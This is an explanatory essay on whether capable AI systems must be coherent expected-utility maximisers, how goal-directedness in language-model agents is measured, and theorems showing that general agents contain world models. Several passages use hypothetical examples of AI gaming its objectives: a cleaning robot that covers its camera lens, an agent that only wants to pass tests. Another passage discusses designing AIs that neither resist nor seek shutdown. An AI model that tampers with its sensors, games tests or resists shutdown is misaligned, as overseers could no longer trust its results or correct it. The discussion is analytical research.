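Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows what the coherence argument needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem, which people also often cite, does concern policies that do worse than some alternative whatever happens, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

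Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something, because there are two ways to have no preference between a pair of options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function over these items can represent this gap, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg with a dollar would have to be better than the album.

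The simplest money pump against such a person starts with them holding the egg. An exploiter offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The person has no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and lose a dollar. Thornley points out that they can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar. He shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

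Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He holds that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get. Once the egg is gone, having owned it is no reason to refuse a trade. Using this principle and some others, he constructs a longer money pump that does force a loss. The person pays a small fee at the start because they can't rule out later accepting something even worse.

His principle is plausible for rational people, but an AI could easily keep a record of the options it has turned down, and its developers might well train it to use one. Doody raises a more serious problem for Thornley in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it follows any plausible decision theory that rules out preferring one option to another that never does worse. Thornley's defence assumes transitive strict preferences,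 so if Doody is right, it may not cover choices under uncertainty. Bales also suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds, and no series of swaps that returns to its starting point has a positive total price. Then the agent cannot have a cycle of three strict preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but said it rules out only cycles, not every violation of transitivity. The theorem also assumes completeness, as Shah acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every swap. Shah and Thornley agreed that an argument for AI risk needs a separate reason to expect the AI to have goals.

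*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving AI incomplete preferences and utilities that violate continuity. One problem it addresses is how to build an agent that works well while it is on but neither resists nor seeks shutdown. A preferential gap between staying on and shutting down might help, because a small advantage to either option would not make the agent prefer it. If designs like this work, developers can choose whether a capable AI maximises expected utility.

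### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

Even if every violation of the axioms did make a sure loss possible, a capable AI might still violate them when the losses were rare or took a lot of resources to prevent. Bales accepts that developers, market competition and AI systems that help build other AI systems will push AI towards competence, and that this will probably make it less exploitable. He doubts that these pressures will remove every inconsistency.

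Competition doesn't always remove inconsistency. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies keep voting, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a board has to reconcile people who disagree and a single AI may not have to.

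Bales also argues that consistency offers little protection against exploitation. To run a money pump, someone has to know the AI's preferences and have the right goods to trade. Exploiters usually rely on lies, threats or knowledge the other party lacks, and these methods work just as well against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

Consistency also has disadvantages. Developers could put the same effort into improving the AI at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Exact expected-utility maximisation takes too much computation if the AI describes the world in detail. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also treats this as a serious drawback of the classical theory. And an inconsistent AI may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack one of those preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C,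 it would pay to swap C for A. The original AI, which prefers C to A, would see this as paying to make things worse.

An agent can also lose out with no exploiter around, for example by spending energy to go from A to C to B and back to A. Training that scores results will tend to eliminate this behaviour, at least in situations like those in training. Bales thinks this supports only a limited immunity to exploitation. His weaker conclusion, which seems about right, is that capable AI will be pushed towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, mainly in situations that it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk.

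### Every policy maximises something

Shah's best-known objection applies even if an AI satisfies all four axioms. Take any policy at all. For each history *h* and action *a*, define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

and add up the scores over time. If a robot runs for 100 steps, the policy scores 100, and any robot that departs from it even once scores 99 or less. The policy therefore maximises this utility function perfectly, even if all it does is make the robot twitch.

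The construction needs a small correction if the robot's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the policy's tenth action switches the robot off, so the policy scores 10. A robot that did something else at step 10 and then followed the policy for another 90 steps would score 99. Giving 0 for every step from the first departure from the policy onwards fixes this. The robot that departed at step 10 then scores 9, and the policy is best again.

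The academic who lost $3 to the dean also maximises a utility function, if each outcome includes the time at which it occurs. The academic may value holding C after the first swap, B after the second and A after the third, and think the sequence worth more than $3. Bales gives a similar example with fruit. The money pump shows a loss only if having A at the end counts as the same outcome as having A at the start. Similarly, a person with a preferential gap has no utility function over eggs and albums, but whatever they do maximises some function of their whole history.

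Gustafsson blocks this move by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That may be a good rule for judging whether someone is rational, but to predict what an AI will do, people need to know which differences it actually cares about, and the axioms don't specify those.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour.

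Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes AI towards goals. This could happen, for example, if an AI already cares about some outcomes but pursues them wastefully. It would then have a reason to remove its own inconsistencies, which would make it more effective at pursuing those outcomes. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain where the AI's goals come from in the first place.

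### What is the utility function about?

The theorem works for any set of outcomes, such as states of the world, complete histories or camera images. Both versions of the cleaning robot, including the one that covers its lens, can therefore satisfy all four axioms.

The axioms rule out much more if outcomes are states of the world that contain no record of past actions. Suppose a robot repeatedly pays to leave a room and come back, with only its bank balance changed at the end. If the robot also prefers to have more money, a utility function over final states cannot explain this behaviour. But restricting outcomes to such states adds an assumption about what the robot cares about. Training on tasks that people judge by their results gives some reason to accept that assumption, and would also tend to remove a taste for circular trades. The support for the conclusion then comes from the training,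 and the theorem only describes how the resulting preferences fit together.

A utility function of states alone also leaves out things that people may want an AI to care about, such as whether it kept a promise. For example, developers could specify an AI trader that copies a highly profitable trader whenever the trade is legal and otherwise does nothing. A utility function that gives 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it is consistent with the axioms, though training such a trader might be difficult because profits are much easier to measure than legality.

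### Would simple utility functions solve the problem?

Shah's function is usually very complicated, because it has to contain the whole policy. One could repair the argument by assuming that capable agents have *simple* utility functions. Bales mentions two possible reasons for this: simple functions take less computation, and successful agents may generally favour simplicity. The assumption would make the theory useful for predicting behaviour. If a chess program's utility function is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, an observer can predict that it will look for winning moves in positions it has never seen. A function that listed the program's moves one by one would not help the observer predict any others.

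But some simple functions describe systems without goals. A motor on a timer that twitches once a second maximises a function that gives 1 for each scheduled twitch. A planner whose goal was as many twitches as possible would also have a reason to prevent breakdowns and secure its power supply. The two behave alike until something threatens to stop them, so the simplicity of the function doesn't show whether a system has a goal. Some behaviour is also simpler to describe as a rule than as a goal. "Never lie" is a short rule, but a utility function over states of the world that produced the same behaviour would be very complicated.

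Simplicity doesn't determine how far a goal extends either. "Win this game" and "win as many games as possible" are both short, but only the second gives an AI a lasting reason to gain resources, because there is always another game to win.

The repair also relies on a claim about how AI systems turn out, which the axioms cannot establish. Researchers would have to study training to find out whether it favours simple utility functions, and Bales suggests that their findings might matter more than the expected-utility model. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that predicts an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

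Simplicity also does not favour objectives about the state of the world over objectives about the sensors. "The latest reward is high" is about as simple as an objective can be, and it concerns a number that the AI receives. "The floor is clean" is just as short in English, but an AI can only use that objective if something in its world model represents the floor.

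## How goal-directed are AI systems by present measurements?

Experiments can test whether AI systems pursue goals, which the coherence theorems cannot settle. Current language models steer towards the goals in their instructions, but often carelessly, and irrelevant objects can distract them. Researchers have also found plans inside some networks, but most of these plans cover only a few moves or words.

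### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. If it nearly always heads for the cheese, whichever end that is, an observer can predict its movements by assuming that it wants cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

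The observer has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For a single decision, the model of such an agent gives each action *a* a probability

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* · *U*(*a*))

where *U*(*a*) is the action's expected utility and *β* measures competence. If *β* is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if *β* is very large, it almost always chooses the best action. The observer uses whichever *β* predicts best. With *n* actions available, the score is

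goal-directedness = average of [ln P(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

over the actions that the system actually takes.

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth +1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting *β* is ln 2, which predicts that percentage. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. If the mouse's choice has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the score is 0.

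Scores add up over decisions, so ten perfect choices between two options would score 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal. A higher score on a longer task therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger goal.

When nobody knows what the goal might be, the observer can try a class of utility functions and keep the best score. This measure is informative only if the class excludes functions like Shah's, which rewards a policy for doing whatever it does anyway and so would give the twitching robot the highest possible score. The measure also cannot distinguish between goals that recommend the same actions. As long as the cleaning robot cannot cover its lens, "clean floor" and "clean image" may predict its behaviour equally well.

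### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

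For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers test it on each part of the task separately. In one task, the model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then chooses blocks using the errors from that test, which shows how tall the tower would have been if the model had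 measured as carefully in the full task.

In other tasks, the model has to build two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the environment replaces the model's action with a random one 20% of the time and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

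GPT-4o's results show why it helps to separate goal-directedness from ability. It could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. They performed slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

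A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to give short answers, and a model that pursued brevity would stop measuring early. The results are also old for this field, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

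### Looking inside an agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

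On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than favouring one direction.

The researchers then added keys. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another layout, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal of reaching the goal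 square therefore predicts most of the model's behaviour, but a learned association may explain some of the rest.

To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activity. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could identify what was in about 70% of the squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off, but it identified walls much less reliably.

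This rough map helps explain some of the mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. An agent that steered towards its goal using an inaccurate map would make such mistakes. But an inaccurate map would also match some mistakes by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map.

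A separate decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once:

| What the decoder had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

The model's activity therefore contains some information about moves several steps ahead, but not enough to recover most plans. Reasoning seems to replace some of the information about the map and the longer route with information about the next move.

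Information that a probe can read may have no effect on what the network does. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, so they could not show that the particular map they had recovered was guiding the moves. The evidence from the Sokoban network is stronger, because altering the network's internal plan changed its moves to match.

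*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that plan their wording, separating activity that merely contains information about later words from parts of the network that use this information to shape the output. Whether a model had such parts depended on its size and architecture, and strong information about later words did not guarantee them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model's internal states reveal about one another, which avoids the need for probes. It reports that models represent alternatives to the answer they give, to a degree that varies with task difficulty and model quality.

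Most of this evidence is about planning a short way ahead in the text. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), earlier researchers could predict GPT-2's output four tokens ahead from some of its layers. A project that takes hours might involve much longer plans, but a language model can write those down, so it may not need to hold them internally.

The grid study also does not show whether the model's goal was about the grid or about the text it received describing the grid. The text showed the whole grid, so either goal would have produced the same moves. The researchers showed the whole grid partly because language-model agents, including the most advanced ones, did poorly when they could see only part of it.

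### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only measures how well a researcher's formal description fits a system, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different description.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging than they seem. If there is no cheese in the corridor, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look the same, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both 0. That is sensible for a measure of evidence, because behaviour in an empty corridor provides none. A researcher can get evidence by adding cheese. A mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns also provides no evidence, so 0 is sensible there too. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing behaviour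 with ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might deal with such cases.

Their argument about how specifically to describe a goal is better. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player who wins 6–0 may have been trying just to win or to win by as much as possible. Researchers can separate some of these goals by experiment, for example by feeding the mouse first. The experiment with the useless key was of this kind, and it showed that the obvious description of the agent's goal was incomplete. But one can always make a description more specific, so no finite set of experiments will rule out every alternative.

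They also point out that the standard measure assumes a single agent. With two mice in the corridor, one might move away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. To predict what the other mouse will do, the observer has to work out what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. This is a serious problem for measuring AI systems that deal with people and with one another, although the difficulty of computing the answer doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

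Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal-directedness score means nothing until someone specifies the goal and the situation. But two researchers who specify the same ones will get the same score, just as two people measuring a train's speed relative to the ground will agree. The scores can still be useful if the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour in tests also predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

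### Are the mistakes systematic or random?

If an AI consistently pursued the wrong goal, one would expect its mistakes to follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for one by giving models the same task many times and dividing the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all the error is consistent and 1 if all of it is random.

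For example, suppose a robot should stop at a line:

| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 cm past the line | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally often 1 cm and 5 cm past it | 9 | 4 | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| Equally often 3 cm short and 3 cm past it | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, questions about AI safety and repairs to real software, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. This is partly because hard questions take more reasoning. But even among attempts at the same question, the random share was larger in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

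Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall than smaller ones. Their mistakes were more consistent on easy questions, but about as random or more random on the hardest ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

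Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will usually look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are good evidence that models from 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of steps, but weaker evidence about wrong goals, because the main tasks had clear right answers and little in training would have favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly specified objective.

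A consistent goal can also cause random-looking mistakes. A model that aimed to finish quickly would guess at hard questions, and its guesses would vary. When Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, its measurement errors were random, but every model in the test systematically stopped too early.

Randomness may also be fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works less well for an agent acting in the world, which often cannot undo an action and try again.

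### What do long tasks show?

Despite this unreliability, AI systems now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable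 Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's earlier task set had few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

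The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

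AI agents' ability to complete long tasks is some of the best evidence that they are goal-directed for the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of these tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that notices a failed step and finds another way to the same result is steering towards that result, as we would expect from the argument from obstacles.

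But the 12 hours is how long a person would need for the task. A model may finish much sooner, partly because it already knows things the person would have to look up, so it doesn't have to pursue a goal for 12 hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how many obstacles the model met, or whether it dealt with them by searching for a solution or by following learned habits. Since the instructions supply the goal, success doesn't show that the model has any goal of its own or would keep pursuing this one after the task. An agent that wanted working software could have the same horizon as one that only wanted to pass the tests.

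Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

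These gaps could mean that models lack the judgement for such work, or that they have it but don't apply it consistently. Time horizons record only whether the model succeeded, so they can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by testing the parts of these jobs separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks.

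## Does a capable agent need an internal model of the world?

An AI that completes long tasks might have no internal model of the world and rely entirely on learned responses to what it observes. Such a system could not have a model-based objective, because it would have no represented states for the objective to score. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, since the world is its own best model.

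*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an approximate description of how its environment works, whatever its design or training. Anyone who can give the agent goals and see which actions it chooses can recover that description. The proof doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it acts.

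### The agents in the theorem

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal and choose their actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault, so it should choose whichever is more likely to work.

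The agent can do worse than the best possible policy, but the failure rate *δ* limits this shortfall, which is called regret. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability *P*\*, the agent has to achieve it with probability at least (1 − *δ*) · *P*\*. For example, if the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. It has to meet this standard for every goal up to some depth *n*.

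The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as breaking a vase. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random.

### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

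Suppose the cleaning robot's brush jams 10% of the time when the robot starts it on a rug. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can work it out by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left, then start the brush on the rug 20 times, with at most *k* jams
- turn right, then start the brush on the rug 20 times, with more than *k* jams

The robot can't affect how often the brush jams, so it can only pick the more likely alternative. Its first turn reveals its choice, and the researcher can stop the robot there. The researcher then repeats the question with other values of *k*.

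| *k* | Chance of at most *k* jams | Chance of more than *k* jams | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 87.8% | Turn right |
| 1 | 39.2% | 60.8% | Turn right |
| 2 | 67.7% | 32.3% | Turn left |
| 3 | 86.7% | 13.3% | Turn left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at *k* = 2. Dividing 2 by the 20 attempts gives an estimate of 10%. The exact match is lucky, because the estimate can only be a multiple of 5% with 20 attempts. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might already switch at *k* = 1, since 39.2% is more than 60% of 60.8%, and the estimate would then be 5%. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result, the researcher can recover a model of the whole environment.

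Each attempt contains two sub-goals, which are to start the brush on the rug and to get a particular result. The first turn adds one more, so 20 attempts make a goal of depth 41. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For the brush, where *P* is 0.1, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Attempts | Failure rate 0.2 | Failure rate 0.9 |
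|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 0.075 | 0.212 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.095 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.030 |

Halving the error requires goals about four times as deep. As the last column shows, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy must have an accurate model if it achieves that rate on deep enough goals.

Rare events are an exception. If the brush jammed only 0.1% of the time, the largest possible error at depth 41 with a failure rate of 0.2 would be about 0.8 percentage points, or eight times the true probability. An agent could treat the jam as impossible and still meet the standard.

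The result also doesn't hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. To choose well, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to give the desired outcome, not how likely that outcome is. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices don't narrow down any of the probabilities.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then queried them with goals of various depths. At a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so fell short of the theorem's standard. However, the agents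 planned with explicit models, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it does not show that agents built without a model acquire one.

### How general does the agent have to be?

The standard is hard to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that never choose at random and react only to the current state and the goal. They prove that an imperfect agent of this kind cannot keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 1 as goals become arbitrarily deep. They expect a real agent's model to be accurate only in places. An agent that shops online has to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it may be wrong about pages it never needs.

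Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. The error is at most about 1/(2*n*) plus a term that grows with the failure rate, so a competent agent doesn't need very deep goals to show that it has learned the transition accurately. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment that people already understand.

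Other results also require less of the agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret over a set of test goals, and allows agents to choose at random. This helps explain why the experiment worked with agents that failed some goals completely. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that if an agent is competent at a limited set of intended outcomes, its policy contains a partial world model covering the relevant actions.

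An agent with only one goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who starts with no idea of the environment's probabilities and then learns the best policy for a single reward function. With *N* states and *m* actions, the observer gains exactly *N* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to write down one of five actions for each state. A full model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

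So the theorem's conclusion depends on the variety of goals as well as their depth. It applies much better to a general assistant than to a system that does only one job, however well.

### When the agent cannot see everything

The cleaning robot doesn't see the complete state of the world, and neither do most real systems. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that receive only partial observations and may choose at random. The failure rate must be below one half for this to work, because an agent that tossed a coin between turning left and turning right would get at least half the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing about the brush from its choices. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

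Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The researcher could ask such a robot to choose between, say, two jams in a row and 20 clean starts in a row. With pairs like this, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than in the original theorem.

Surprisingly, the extension to partial observation covers even a world in which every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals are about the true states and have no deadline. After its first choice, an agent can move at random and will eventually make all the attempts the goal requires. It may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely, and it uses this knowledge in its first action.

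This is much less than tracking the state of a room. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. More importantly, the result fails if the goals are about observations. When every state looks the same, an agent can perfectly produce the desired observations without knowing anything about the states behind them. Success at observation-based goals therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the hidden facts that a model-based objective would need.

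Nayebi's results show more precisely what an agent must remember when it observes only part of the world. He considers bets about what an agent will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose the cleaning robot's camera shows a spotless image, either because the robot cleaned the floor or because it covered the lens. The robot has to bet on whether it will see dust with the lens uncovered. The chance is 10% if it cleaned and 90% if it covered the lens. A robot that remembers what it did can win 90% of its bets. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it will win only half of its bets on average.

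Low regret on such bets therefore requires a memory that separates the two cases. But the tasks determine how much of the world an agent has to represent, so if no task ever depends on what is under the cover, the robot doesn't need to remember it. Nayebi also notes that different hidden worlds can produce identical observations, and performance on tasks about observations cannot then show which of those worlds the agent is in.

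### Recoverable models and consulted models

If a robot ran on a giant table with an entry for every history and every goal, and the entries were good enough, the theorem would apply to it. A researcher could work out from the robot's policy, by looking at its first turns, that the brush jams 10% of the time. But the robot would have no model to consult and would never predict a jam. It would look up each action in the table, as the table-based noughts-and-crosses player does.

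Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The informal essay *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes the alternative, a planning loop that searches a model for actions that would bring about a chosen result. A model-based objective needs something like this loop, because *u*(*s*) applies to predicted states and the table contains none.

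A researcher could recover a model from the table and build a planner that uses it to pursue an objective. The planner would be a new agent with its own objective. Richens and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, checking the safety of an agent's plans against the model recovered from it. This could be valuable when a capable agent knows more about its environment than its supervisors do.

Many systems fall between the table and the planner. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes several ways to use a learned model of the world. An agent can plan with the model while it acts, or developers can train a policy on simulated experience that the model generates. The trained policy may then choose actions directly, without using the model.

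The model an agent consults can also be wrong, and the recovery procedure doesn't by itself reveal this. The original theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the procedure recovers the real probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that if one assumes instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs. For example, a robot that wrongly believed the brush jammed 30% of the time, and planned perfectly on that basis, would switch at *k* = 6. The researcher would get 30%, the figure the robot used in its plans.

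There are still reasons to expect capable agents to consult models. The argument that search is a compact way to store behaviour also applies to models, since one model could serve every goal. *Convergence Towards World-Models* adds that the further a result is from an agent's actions, the more intermediate causes the agent must account for, and that a system that doesn't initially know what brings reward gains from learning as much as it can. These arguments make some kind of model likely. The essay's stronger suggestion, that learning tends towards a complete model of the environment, is harder to accept, because a system has limited capacity and may do well while ignoring much of the world.

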